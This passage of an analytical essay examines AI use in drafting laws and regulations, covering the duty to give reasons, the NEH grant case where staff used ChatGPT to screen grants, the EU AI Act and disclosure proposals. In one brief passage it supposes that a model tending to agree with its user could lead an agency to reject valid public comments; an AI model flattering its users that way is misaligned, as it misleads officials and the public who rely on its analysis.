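Congress was losing drafting expertise long before ChatGPT. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) describes how Ward Hussey, the main drafter of US tax law for much of the postwar period, questioned committee staff about their policy choices and the alternatives before he wrote anything. In the mid-1990s, the House tax committee stopped holding purely conceptual discussions and began to require legislative text first. Committee staff numbers fell after 1994, and drafting became more dispersed. The post suggests that generative AI may be the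 endpoint of this "deskilling", because a chatbot can turn an idea into a bill without any discussion of the policy. It also describes a more hopeful possibility, in which staff use AI repeatedly during that discussion, for example to raise the kind of questions Hussey would have asked.

The history makes the worry more plausible but doesn't establish what AI will do to drafters' skills, and there is very little direct evidence. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* repeats a claim from Politico's interviews that congressional staff who draft with AI no longer have to "learn the issue as deeply". This claim is anecdotal and concerns the people who send bills to the office, not the lawyers who review them. The Minnesota trial with law students found no immediate loss of skill, but it didn't test the effects of relying on AI for years. No study appears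 to have followed legislative drafters for that long.

An office doesn't have to wait for such a study. It could have every new lawyer draft some bills without AI and then compare them with AI versions, which would also provide the missing baseline error rate. This would use up some of the time AI saves. If AI saved three hours per bill and junior lawyers drafted one bill in four without it, the average saving on their bills would fall to 2.25 hours, before counting the time senior lawyers spend correcting their drafts. That seems worthwhile to keep people who can review a draft, but it will be hard for an office that has already promised the full saving to its finance ministry.

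## Whether approving a text can replace writing it

A lawyer who drafts a bill without AI has to work out what each clause should do, but might approve an AI draft without doing so. The safety argument's sixth premise is that approval still supplies the judgement that law-making requires. This is plausible when officials settle the policy and their reasons before asking for a draft, but doubtful when the choices or the reasons first appear in the draft. Whether approval is enough is also a legal question for US agencies, and no court appears to have answered it yet.

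### The duty to give reasons

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires US federal agencies to explain their rules and respond to significant public comments. Most of the explanation goes into a preamble, which is often much longer than the rule. A court can set the rule aside if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious".

In *State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation for its choice. The road safety agency had dropped a requirement for automatic seat belts or airbags without considering a rule that required airbags alone. The duty therefore covers repeals as well as new rules.

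Published reasons let outsiders check a decision. If a tax authority explains why casinos must file monthly returns, a casino can show that the explanation is wrong. Deeks (2020), who studied reasons that governments keep secret, argues that even unpublished reasons improve decisions and constrain the people who make them. An AI-written preamble might give outsiders plenty to check, but it is much less clear that approving one makes officials think about the decision.

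### Dooling's argument

In *Ghostwriting the Government*, Dooling (2025) argues that approving a text is not enough when an official has a duty to reason. She gives a shorter version of the argument in *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand*. The argument has four steps.

1. Agencies have a legal duty to give reasons for their rules.
2. Writing is part of forming those reasons, because people often discover a problem with an idea only when they try to write it down.
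3. A person who edits a finished draft is tempted to accept its framing, especially when short of time.
4. An agency that outsources the writing of its reasons therefore breaches its duty, even if an official edits the result.

The argument applies to lobbyists and contractors as well as to AI. It allows agency staff, rather than the cabinet secretary, to write rules, because Dooling regards a rule as the product of the whole agency. She accepts that government has many good uses for AI, but she objects to outsourcing the preamble and the regulatory analysis, where the agency explains its choices.

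The duty to give reasons is well established for US agencies. The other steps are open to more dispute.

### What writing adds

Judges sometimes say that a decision "won't write", meaning that it seemed right until they tried to justify it on paper. The same can happen to a regulation. Suppose the tax authority wants small casinos to file monthly because it believes they are more likely to go out of business before paying their tax. An official who writes this justification has to support it, so they look up the figures and may find that small casinos fail no more often than large ones. A language model could write the same justification, and an official who only reads it may find it reasonable enough to approve without checking the figures.

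Oldfather (2008), in *Writing, Cognition, and the Nature of the Judicial Function*, reviewed psychological research on whether writing improves decisions. He concluded that it usually helps or makes no difference, but sometimes makes a decision worse. Psychologists call the harmful effect "verbal overshadowing". It can occur when people have to put into words a judgement that depends on many details they can't easily describe, such as whether a witness seems honest.

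Most rule-making is unlike that, because an agency has to state general conditions precisely. The research therefore gives Dooling some support, though Oldfather warns against drawing broad conclusions from experiments on situations far outside the law. He also notes that English judges have long given their reasons orally and largely without preparation. Writing is evidently not the only way to reason carefully. Three officials who spend two hours arguing about monthly filing may well think harder than one who types the preamble alone.

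Experiments on anchoring support the claim that a finished draft influences its editor. But they measure an average effect, and some editors rethink a draft from the beginning. An official who wrote down the reasons for monthly filing before opening the AI's version is in a much better position than one who first read the reasons there. Dooling's conclusion treats these two officials alike, which seems too strict. A strict rule is easier to apply, though, because nobody outside the agency can see how hard an editor thought.

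### Officials who sign other people's work

One objection is that officials already sign texts they didn't write. The federal appeals courts received 3,899 cases in 1960 and 60,661 in 2003, and Oldfather reports that most judges now edit their law clerks' drafts instead of writing opinions themselves. If this were a breach of duty, much of the American judiciary would be committing it.

Dooling's idea of the whole agency as author is a fairly good answer when agency staff write the text. If a junior official discovers while writing that small casinos fail no more often than large ones, she can tell her manager. The agency has learned something, even if its head reads only the final version. When an AI system writes the text, nobody at the agency makes discoveries by writing it.

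Contractors are a harder case. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, commissioned Dooling and Rachel Potter to study the role of contractors in rule-making. They interviewed some 45 officials, contractors and other experts, according to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship. In *Regulatory Body Shops*, they argue that dependence on contractors threatens the quality of an agency's reasoning and could put its rules at legal risk. They acknowledge that some agencies use contractors because they lack staff. Dooling is therefore consistent in objecting to both contractors and AI, but her conclusion would require agencies to change their existing use of contractors as well as refuse AI.

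Courts sometimes object to outsourced writing. In 2004 a federal appeals court rebuked a trial judge for adopting an opinion that one of the parties had prepared. But that party had an interest in winning, and an AI system has no comparable stake in when casinos file their returns. Dooling nevertheless counts AI systems among "outside interests". The description fits better when a rule affects the system's supplier, as a rule regulating AI companies would.

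Another objection is that parts of a rule are mechanical. For example, the US health department issued a rule that corrected nearly 100 citations. Someone had to check the corrections, but typing them by hand would have taught that person very little. This doesn't much weaken Dooling's argument, which concerns explanations and analysis. The practical difficulty is that a policy choice can look mechanical. In a table of filing dates, a deadline of 2 January would make every casino's accountants work over the new year.

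### When the author has already decided

People can also write without reconsidering anything. In *Ticking the Boxes*, Aida discusses the criticism that agencies put so much work into a proposal that they become attached to it before the public has commented. If officials use the comments only to practise their rebuttals, it might seem that little would be lost if AI wrote the replies.

Aida answers that writing a defence can still change the writer's mind. A junior employee told to rebut a comment may develop qualms while drafting. If a manager instead tells an AI system to "rebut and reject all critical comments", the agency is much less likely to discover that a critic was right. Even a neutral prompt could have this effect if the model tends to agree with its user.

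She imagines a housing department that uses AI to draft a proposed repeal, analyse the comments and write the final notice, with a person reviewing each document. The public might get longer and more individual replies than usual. But perhaps nobody at the department would have read even the best comments in full or discussed them with a colleague.

No one knows how often writing a reply changes an official's mind. Aida notes that courts have a test for whether a final rule differs so much from the proposal that the agency must consult again. This suggests that agencies sometimes change course, but it doesn't show that writing replies causes them to. An agency could compare how often its rules changed between proposal and final version before and after it began using AI for replies. A sharp fall would be a reason to look more closely, though it wouldn't prove that AI was responsible.

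AI could also make some officials more open-minded. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, Jordan Ascher's essay for the Harvard Journal on Legislation, recommends asking a model for the main counterarguments before it reaches a conclusion. Ascher reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6, when instructed to be candid, generally declined to make legal arguments that were objectively wrong. So models are less compliant than Aida fears, at least with suitable instructions. But the agency writes those instructions, and it doesn't have the same control over an employee's qualms.

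Aida also warns that AI could preserve procedures while making them less useful. Critics say the current process takes too much time. If AI makes compliance easy, there will be less pressure to simplify the process, even though fewer officials may be engaging with what the public says.

### The comparison with a junior employee

Ascher takes a more permissive view than Dooling. He compares language models to law clerks, junior lawyers and research assistants. On this view, an agency can use AI to prepare research, comment summaries and even prose for a public document, if its staff review the work rigorously. The agency should produce no more AI text than its staff can properly review. Tasks that directly shape a rule need further review by senior staff.

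The comparison is useful because every large organisation has experience with subordinates who make mistakes. A good manager gives clear instructions, checks more carefully when more is at stake, and doesn't send out a junior's first draft unread. These habits would prevent many bad uses of AI.

Ascher acknowledges that a model lacks a human worker's subjective judgement, understanding of context and professional accountability. These differences matter most when a reviewer wants to know why a sentence is in the draft. A junior lawyer who proposed monthly filing can say which reports she read and which point she was unsure about. A model will also answer, but its answer is newly generated text that may not describe how it produced the original sentence.

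A manager also gets to know a junior lawyer, and may learn that she is careful with figures but weak on treaties. Similar knowledge about a model can go out of date as soon as the supplier updates it. Review of a junior's work normally relies on the reviewer knowing more than the junior. A model may draw on more tax law than the official who checks its draft knows, so the official can't always rely on greater experience. This makes the model more useful for suggesting ideas, but it makes its drafting harder to supervise.

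Dooling and Ascher agree that a quick signature is not enough, and Ascher quotes Dooling's warning that people who skip the writing can easily skip the thinking. They differ on whether careful review can supply that thinking. An experiment could test this by giving officials a policy with a hidden flaw, such as monthly filing justified by a false belief about small casinos. Half would write the reasons themselves and half would edit AI-written reasons. The researchers would then count how many in each group decided the policy should change. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment with regulators.

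### Justifying the model under existing law

An agency may need to explain its use of AI even if Dooling's argument fails. Ascher and Lewis argue in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that the Administrative Procedure Act plausibly already requires such an explanation.

In *State Farm*, the Supreme Court listed faults that make an agency's action arbitrary. These include relying on factors Congress did not intend the agency to consider, ignoring an important aspect of the problem, and giving an explanation that contradicts the evidence. A language model can introduce each of these faults. In drafting a rule that requires casinos to file monthly, for example, it might justify the rule with a goal that isn't in the tax act, leave out the cost to small casinos, or misread the failure figures in a long file.

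Ascher and Lewis then compare language models with the mathematical models that agencies use to estimate things such as the effects of pollution. Courts already require an agency to explain a mathematical model's assumptions and methods, defend them if challenged, and be aware of the model's limits. Ascher and Lewis conclude that an agency using a language model must reasonably explain how it chose and developed the model, what instructions it gave, how it validated the outputs, and why it considers the results reliable.

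For the casino regulation, the tax authority might publish the prompt it used to summarise objections and name the model and version. It could also say that the model had found 96 of the 100 significant objections in three earlier consultations, and that officials had read all the longer responses themselves. A casino could then argue that the earlier consultations were too simple to be a fair test.

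The comparison with mathematical models is only partly convincing. An expert can examine the equations in a pollution model, but an agency often can't examine a commercial language model in the same way. The Center for Progressive Reform points out that SweetREX, the tool for finding regulations to repeal, runs mainly on Google's Gemini, so the government is unlikely to know fully how the model was trained. If courts demanded a complete account of a model's workings, agencies could hardly use commercial models. It seems more reasonable for courts to demand good test results on similar tasks.

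The comparison also fits some uses better than others. If an agency relies on a model's summary of 50,000 comments, the justification for its rule depends partly on the model's reliability. That reliability hardly matters when an official uses a model to shorten a paragraph she wrote and then checks every word, because the agency isn't relying on the model.

Ascher and Lewis add that agencies must actually deliberate. DOGE's plan for mass repeals allowed a person 12 minutes to review each AI-generated proposal to repeal a rule, and 0.01 seconds of review per public comment. One federal appeals court has said that an agency may breach its duty to consider comments if it relies on "severely skewed" staff summaries of them. That wording implies fair summaries are acceptable, so an agency could probably defend an accurate AI summary too.

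They also mention a rule against officials whose minds are "unalterably closed", though they know of no case where anyone has met that standard. They call their analysis provisional and aim it mainly at extreme plans in which people merely approve a model's output. They leave open how much of it applies when officials do substantial work of their own, which is the more common and harder case.

### The nearest court ruling

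No court appears to have ruled on whether an agency may adopt a regulation based on reasons written by AI. The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (2026) notes that scholars of the "arbitrary and capricious" standard have assumed the decision-makers under review are human.

The closest decision is *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026), in which a federal judge in New York found that the government had unlawfully cancelled more than 1,400 humanities grants worth over $100 million. Staff from DOGE had looked for grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). One of them, Justin Fox, gave ChatGPT short descriptions of the projects and asked whether each related "at all" to DEI, without defining the term.

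Fox asked ChatGPT for a factual answer, and it answered yes to a scholarly edition of all surviving inscribed legislation from classical Rome, on the ground that the edition would contribute to understanding Roman history and law. A prompt can therefore produce a useless reason without explicitly demanding a yes.

The termination letters carried the name of the agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, but somebody else typed his signature. DOGE's staff had rejected his recommendation to keep some of the grants, and he didn't know that ChatGPT had produced the reasons in the spreadsheet. McMahon found that DOGE, not McDonald, had made the decisions. She also found no evidence that DOGE's staff had meaningfully reviewed ChatGPT's reasons. She rejected the suggestion that ChatGPT, and not the government, was responsible for any discrimination, writing that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen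 instrument".

An earlier order in the same case is more relevant to Ascher and Lewis's proposal. The government had first produced 27 documents as the record of its decision, and none of them mentioned AI. The court held that the record was incomplete and ordered the government to add to it. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, which the court needed to see whether the stated reasons were the real ones. An agency that relies on AI output to make a rule would be wise to keep the prompts and answers, since a court may well ask for them.

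The final judgment doesn't settle whether approving a text can replace writing it, because it rested on free speech, equal protection and DOGE's lack of legal authority, not on the duty to give reasons for a regulation. The facts were also extreme, because hardly anyone had reviewed anything. The question would be much closer if experienced officials had spent a week editing an AI-written preamble. Even the ruling on the grants may not be final. When it came out in May 2026, it was unclear whether the government would appeal, according to the Free Speech Center's *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional*.

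### Supplying knowledge and exercising judgement

Mauro Zamboni, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, suggests a division of work that doesn't depend on who types the text. In the abstract of his article, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Zamboni on Artificial Intelligence in Legislative Governance* (2026), he distinguishes acquiring, organising, analysing and communicating knowledge from legislative judgement. This judgement includes deciding the future direction of the law, balancing competing interests, publicly justifying the choice and taking responsibility for it. He argues that AI can greatly strengthen the supply of knowledge, but that judgement should remain with institutions that have democratic authority. Gangi Chiodo's study of the Italian parliament, *The hand on the pen* (2026), draws a similar line between algorithmic assistance and algorithmic authorship.

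When officials ask which acts the casino tax would affect, they mainly want information. Counsel have to check a model's list for mistakes and omissions, but writing the list themselves would add little judgement. Deciding what to do about a conflict on the list, such as the double relief for gifts to treatment charities, does require judgement.

**Summarising objections.** What people wrote is a matter of fact, but which objections deserve an answer is partly a judgement. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether commenters support a proposed rule, oppose it or are neutral. A charity might write that it supports the casino tax but that the return would force it to disclose the names of patients. Labelling this response "support" would be correct but would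 hide its most important part.

Ascher is unsure whether agencies can verify AI summaries of large comment files without repeating the work. He suggests testing the tool on past rule-makings, or checking its summary against comments that officials have independently identified as significant. AI can then group the comments, while officials read the serious objections in the original and decide how to answer them. An official may approve a fluent reply to the charity about the importance of transparency without finding out whether the authority really needs the names, which they would have to do if they wrote the answer themselves.

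A model can list the penalties for late returns in other tax acts and calculate what each would cost. A fixed penalty of €5,000 is 10 per cent of the tax bill for a casino that owes €50,000, but only 0.1 per cent for one that owes €5 million. A penalty of 1 per cent of the tax owed would cost the first casino €500 and the second €50,000. The model can supply these figures, but the minister and parliament should decide whether the two casinos pay the same amount or the same share, and how severe the penalty is.

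If the model's draft contains "€5,000", a minister who approves it may not realise that there was a choice. It would be better to show the minister both options and their effects, and to record the decision before anyone generates the clause. The minister needn't write the clause. Once the decision is recorded, approving the clause can mean confirming that it does what the minister decided.

Zamboni also argues that legislation shapes the future, while AI depends on knowledge of the past. This is a weaker basis for his distinction, because people rely on precedent too, and a model can suggest a penalty that no existing act contains. Aida expects AI to eventually surpass people at some complex predictions, such as which drugs are too dangerous to allow. Even then, people will have to decide how much risk to accept in return for a treatment. Authority and responsibility are therefore better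 reasons to reserve such choices for people than any supposed limit on what AI can imagine.

### Why legislators are different

Dooling observes that US regulators have a stronger legal duty to give written reasons than either judges or legislators. Agency officials usually don't face elections, so written reasons let a court check that they have stayed within the statute and considered the evidence. Legislators answer to voters and usually owe no written reasons. (The European Union is an exception, since its treaties require legislative acts to state the reasons for them.)

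Legislators also openly rely on other people to write for them. *Law Clerks*, an essay on the drafting of judicial opinions, asks why people have so many more doubts about judges' clerks than about congressional staff. One likely answer is that readers expect an opinion to contain the judge's own reasoning, whereas a legislator mainly votes on a bill. Dooling's legal argument has little force against an AI-drafted statute, because legislators usually have no duty to give written reasons.

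The sixth premise can still fail in a parliament. A legislature can lawfully pass a clause that nobody has thought about, as Porto Alegre's council may have done with the exception for negligent owners. In most countries, courts can't annul a statute merely because legislators gave it too little thought, so ensuring that they think about it has to rely more on parliament's own procedures. Alberta's minister, for example, could explain to the assembly why the government chose its figure for local grain.

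If Deeks is right that unpublished reasons improve decisions, a ministry could require them even where the law doesn't. Before anyone generates a clause, the responsible official would write a page listing the main choices, the options the ministry rejected and why. For the casino tax, the page would cover promotional credit, the relief for charitable gifts and the penalty for late returns. Legislative counsel could then check the AI draft against this page and send back any choice the page doesn't explain.

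## Rules, disclosure and responsibility

Few rules require a ministry to record its choices before anyone generates a clause, so most ministries that keep such a record do so voluntarily. The safety argument's seventh premise is that someone is answerable for the law, knows that AI was used, and can refuse its use. Legislators and agency heads are nearly always answerable for what they adopt. It is much less certain that they know about the AI, because neither the EU's AI Act nor US executive guidance clearly requires anyone to tell them which clauses a system drafted. If they don't know, they can't refuse, as the councillors of Porto Alegre found.

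Promises of human oversight differ a lot in strength. A court or regulator can enforce binding law, but an institution can usually ignore guidance without penalty. A statement of practice, such as a minister's answer in parliament, only reports what an institution believes it does.

### Articles 10 and 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 is binding law. It bans a few uses of AI, sets detailed requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, and sets lighter transparency requirements for certain others, such as chatbots. It sets no specific requirements for most AI systems. Articles 10 and 14 cover only high-risk systems.

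Under Article 10, the provider, usually the company that develops the system, must have procedures covering where the system's training, validation and testing data came from and how people labelled, cleaned and updated them. It must also check the data for gaps and harmful biases. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. If the article applied to legal drafting tools, a provider that trained one on thousands of repealed acts without marking them as repealed would probably violate it.

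A retrieval collection is a harder case because it isn't clearly training, validation or testing data. Article 26 may help, because it requires the deployer (the institution that uses a high-risk system) to ensure that input data under its control are relevant and sufficiently representative.

Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to:

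- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- stop it.

Article 26 adds that the deployer must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The two articles come close to the seventh premise, because they call for a reviewer who knows the tool's limits and has the authority to reject its output. But they don't require anyone to measure how many errors the reviewers catch. Awareness of bias is also a weak safeguard, as the Joint Research Centre's experiment showed.

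None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk duties for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, and postponed the high-risk duties for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates to 2 August 2028.

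### The case for calling it a gap

Law-making is not on the high-risk list. The nearest category in Annex III is "administration of justice and democratic processes". Rangone and Megale (2025), in *Risks Without Rights?*, explain that this covers only systems for courts and similar bodies, and systems that could influence elections or voting behaviour. The category doesn't mention drafting bills, sorting consultation responses or grouping amendments, so Articles 10 and 14 will not normally apply to these uses even after December 2027.

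Rangone and Megale, legal scholars at LUMSA University in Rome, consider this a gap because the Act aims to protect fundamental rights, democracy and the rule of law, and AI in law-making can harm all three. For example, a tool that searches for redundant rules might lead a government to repeal a provision on affirmative action, which could violate the right to non-discrimination. Poor grouping of consultation responses could make a minority opinion look like the majority's. Rangone and Megale accept that many people take part in making a law but doubt they would notice such problems, partly because of automation bias.

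They want the safeguards to depend on how a tool is used. For "core" uses, such as drafting, finding rules to repeal and analysing consultations, they want oversight by experts from different fields, transparency, explainability and public datasets. For "quasi-core" uses, such as grouping amendments and assessing a law's likely impact, they think transparency and public datasets should be enough. For "ancillary" uses, such as transcription and translation, they would require only a public register. They also count summaries of bills as ancillary, which seems too relaxed, because a member who reads only the summary may vote on the basis of its mistakes.

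Elected representatives must vote for a bill before it binds anyone, but that is not enough to explain why the Act's list omits law-making. The list includes systems that help judges research and interpret the law, even though a judge still makes the decision.

The limits of the EU's powers are a better explanation. Rangone and Megale acknowledge that the Act rests mainly on the EU's power to regulate the internal market, and that the EU has no general power to harmonise national human rights law. Telling national parliaments how to write their laws would be constitutionally sensitive. The EU may have good reason to leave the matter to the member states, but doing so doesn't reduce the risk.

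Rangone and Megale make a good case that the omission leaves a risk uncovered, but it is less clear that high-risk status would reduce it much. The Act exempts some listed systems that only perform a narrow procedural task or improve work a person has already completed, and providers would probably claim these exemptions for many legislative tools. The duties also fall mostly on the provider, while review is often weak mainly because the drafting office is short of time and staff.

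The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, don't fill the gap either, because they don't cover bills written with a model. They require providers to document their models and, for the most powerful ones, to test for and reduce serious risks. Rangone and Megale add that these rules may not apply to a parliament that builds its own model, since they begin to apply when someone supplies a model as part of a commercial activity.

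Changing the list in Annex III would be slow. The European Commission can add new uses only within the existing categories, and Rangone and Megale doubt that drafting laws counts as a "democratic process" in the Act's sense. The European Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act to add a new category. Rangone and Megale therefore prefer EU guidelines and voluntary codes of conduct with measurable goals, which the Inter-Parliamentary Union could help to write for parliaments. Member states could also set binding rules for their own authorities, but the rules would then differ between countries.

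### A disclosure duty that review removes

Article 50 of the Act also applies to systems that are not high-risk. An institution that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. Under the Act's original timetable, this duty began on 2 August 2026. Rangone and Megale think it may cover laws in official journals and the results of consultations, though one could argue that a statute is published to bind people, not just to inform them.

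The duty doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Nearly every parliament and ministry would claim this exception. If Alberta were in the EU, its government could probably have published the Whisky Act without mentioning AI, because legislative counsel had reviewed it.

This exception is reasonable for a newspaper, whose editor vouches for the article, but it works badly for legislation. It assumes that the review was good enough, and a legislator would want to use the disclosure to judge whether it was.

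### Whether the US memorandum covers drafting

On 3 April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued Memorandum M-25-21 on federal agencies' use of AI. Skerry's *Don't Believe the Hype* describes it as pushing agencies to adopt AI quickly. The paper was written for Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposes agencies' use of AI at every stage of rule-making, but faster adoption is the memorandum's stated priority. Agencies must follow the memorandum because it is a White House instruction, but a casino harmed by a badly drafted regulation normally couldn't enforce it in court.

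The memorandum covers agencies' use of AI in general, so it applies to the tools officials use to draft regulations, but it sets no separate rules for drafting. Its main safeguards, including testing before use, an impact assessment and human oversight, apply only to "high-impact" AI, which is AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety.

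It is debatable whether AI drafting meets that test. A pipeline safety rule clearly has a binding effect on safety, but an agency could argue that its officials' judgement was the principal basis for the rule and that the AI only supplied a draft. An agency that acted on this argument would be using the promise of human review as a reason not to apply the safeguards that would make the review more reliable. The argument would be much weaker if the agency had relied on a model to choose the rule's requirements.

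The US Advancing American AI Act of 2022 requires agencies to publish an inventory of their current and planned uses of AI. The public can learn from an entry such as "assistance with drafting regulations" that an agency has a tool, but not which regulations it was used to draft. Skerry expects more disclosure under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to disclose the technical studies and data behind a rule. Together with the duty to give reasons, this requirement may oblige an agency to explain AI that affected its decision.

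### The dispute over public comments

Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* describes a July 2026 panel where the argument over AI in US rule-making continued. A left-leaning coalition of groups that support regulation sponsored the panel, and most of the speakers in the article are critics.

Cary Coglianese, a professor of regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, told the panel that contractors used to photocopy public comments, cut them up and sort the pieces into categories. He said software now does this quickly and "rather effectively". The tests of the British tool Consult broadly support him on sorting, but not on finding an objection that only one person makes.

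Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights warned that officials could tell an AI system to ignore every comment that mentions race or gender. He offered no example of an agency doing this, and based his concern on government staff's use of ChatGPT to screen humanities grants. Discarding such comments by hand might involve dozens of employees, any of whom could object, while one official could write the prompt alone. This is a good reason to keep the prompts in the consultation record.

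Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the main US trade union federation, argued that courts may struggle to review decisions that rely on a "black box". This slightly overstates the problem, because courts judge the reasons an agency gives and can't observe officials' thinking either. But an official can testify about why she rejected a comment. If a model selected the comments and nobody kept its instructions or answers, courts may have nothing comparable to examine.

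Comments themselves may come from AI. Skerry reports that Southern California's air pollution authority received more than 20,000 AI-generated comments against a proposal to phase out gas appliances, and then rejected the proposal. The comments may have influenced the decision, but the order of events doesn't prove it. Public Citizen accepts that people may use AI to write or edit their own comments, but objects to bots that submit opinions no real person holds. This distinction is sensible because an agency mainly needs to know whether a real person or organisation holds the view a comment expresses, not which software was used to edit it.

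### Two sets of guidance for parliaments

The Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British public body that supports democracy abroad, published *Guidelines for AI in parliaments* in July 2024. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's guidelines have the same title but are a separate document. Twenty-two experts from 16 countries wrote the foundation's 40 guidelines: ten on ethics, nine on privacy and security, seven on system design, six on governance, five on training, and three on artificial general intelligence. The guidelines' principles include human control over AI systems and the autonomy of the decision-maker.

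The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, which brings together members of national parliaments from 46 countries, has not got as far. A March 2025 motion in the Assembly, *Use of artificial intelligence by parliaments*, proposed that it consider preparing guidelines. In June 2026, Bergamini's *Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence* still listed the report on this subject as work in progress.

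Later that month the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe adopted a general resolution, *Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence* (2026), which calls for democratic oversight of AI systems from development to deployment. It mainly addresses governments and companies and doesn't set rules for a parliament's own drafting tools.

| | Westminster Foundation for Democracy | Parliamentary Assembly |
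|---|---|---|
| Who reviews the output? | People must keep control, but each parliament has to appoint its reviewers | The resolution names no reviewer for parliaments' own tools |
| Who can withdraw a tool? | Each parliament has to give someone this power | The resolution has no rule on this |
| Does anyone check compliance? | The foundation can't enforce its advice | The resolution isn't binding on parliaments |

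The foundation's guidelines are therefore much more useful to a parliament today, but they are advice for writing rules and do not replace the rules themselves. A parliament that adopts them should also name an official who can immediately suspend a tool, and have someone outside the project report each year on whether staff followed the rules.

The Council of Europe also has a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which would oblige the countries that join it to protect the integrity of their democratic processes. In its June resolution, the Assembly was still urging countries to ratify it so that it could enter into force.

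### Statements from London and Brussels

On 19 May 2026 the UK's Cabinet Office answered a parliamentary question about whether it had used AI to help draft legislation in the past year. In *Cabinet Office*, Thomas-Symonds (2026) said that officials across government use AI in drafting, most commonly to "check, critique, and otherwise interrogate drafts", and that producing the draft "remains the responsibility of a lead human drafter".

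This explains well who is answerable within the government. It also suggests that British officials mostly use AI in the safer way, with a person drafting and the system looking for mistakes. But it is a minister's general description of practice and doesn't identify any bills, so a member of Parliament who reads it still can't tell whether AI wrote part of the text before the House. It also leaves open whether a lead drafter may refuse to work from an AI draft that a department supplies.

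Roberta Metsola, the European Parliament's president, warned members not to let AI replace the legislative process, according to a Politico report from November 2026 relayed in *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws* (Kitson, 2026). She accepted that AI can help draft amendments, but said it can't replace debate or critical thinking, and that members remain responsible for their decisions. She also wants the Parliament to be open about its use of AI so that citizens can hold members to account.

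European Parliament staff have seen a growing number of AI-written amendments, some of which cite laws that don't exist, according to UA.News' *European Parliament prepares AI use guidelines for MEPs*. The Parliament's secretary-general, Alessandro Chiocchetti, described a member who had received wrong legal advice from an AI tool, which lawyers then needed two days to disprove. This is one anecdote, but it shows how a member who uses AI to save time can create much more work for the institution.

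Since 2024 the Parliament's staff have had to disclose their use of AI, but members, who have the power to vote, have no such duty for speeches or amendments. The administration is preparing guidelines for members based on three principles: disclose the use of AI, keep confidential material out of public tools, and check everything. Kitson reports that making the guidelines binding may require changing the Parliament's rules of procedure.

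The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* reports that MEPs voted by 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, for a resolution that calls for human oversight of AI in EU institutions and rejects purely automated political decisions. The vote is a clear political commitment, but a member who supported the resolution can still table an AI-written amendment without telling anyone.

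### What a useful disclosure would record

A note that "AI assisted in the preparation of this bill" tells a legislator very little, because it could refer to a spelling check or to the whole text. A useful disclosure would record five things. For the relief for gifts to treatment charities in the casino tax example, it might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Tool and version | The model's name, version and supplier, and the date of use |
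| Task | First draft of all three subsections, from the ministry's written instruction |
| Sources | The Gambling Act 2009 and the Tax Administration Act, with the date of each version |
| Reviewer | Legislative counsel checked the text and references; a tax official tested sample cases |
| Changes made | Replaced a deduction with a credit, updated a repealed definition, added the €250,000 limit |

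The model version should be disclosed because a fault may turn up later, and staff will need to find every other clause the same model drafted. The list of changes is probably the most informative item. A long list shows that the reviewers did some work and that the tool made serious mistakes. If the list is empty, a legislator can ask whether the draft was unusually good or nobody read it closely.

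An institution also has to decide which uses of AI to disclose. The AI Act exempts tools that only assist with standard editing from its rule on marking AI output, and Rangone and Megale ask when a system starts to do more than assist. For legislation, a workable rule would be to disclose the use of AI if it supplied or changed words with legal effect, or produced a summary on which someone based a decision. Correcting a comma would require disclosure only if it changed the meaning.

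Timing matters too. Members need the disclosure before the committee stage, when they can still ask questions and amend the text.

### Objections to disclosure

Confidentiality is a serious concern because a prompt may contain legal advice or an unannounced policy. If the ministry published its instructions for the casino tax early, companies could move revenue abroad before the tax began. But the five items don't have to include the full prompt, and the government can publish them with the bill, when the policy is public anyway. The ministry can keep the prompts and outputs on file for a court or an audit office.

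Disclosure also takes time. If an official needs 15 minutes to complete the record for the regulation on filing dates, that is about 7 per cent of the 3.5 hours that AI saved. This is acceptable for a regulation, but it would be a heavy burden for a member with hundreds of minor amendments. Software could complete much of the record. The European Parliament is developing an internal AI platform for sensitive documents, and a system of this kind could automatically record the tool, version and prompt, and identify changes by comparing the first and final drafts. People would only need to add who reviewed the text and what they checked.

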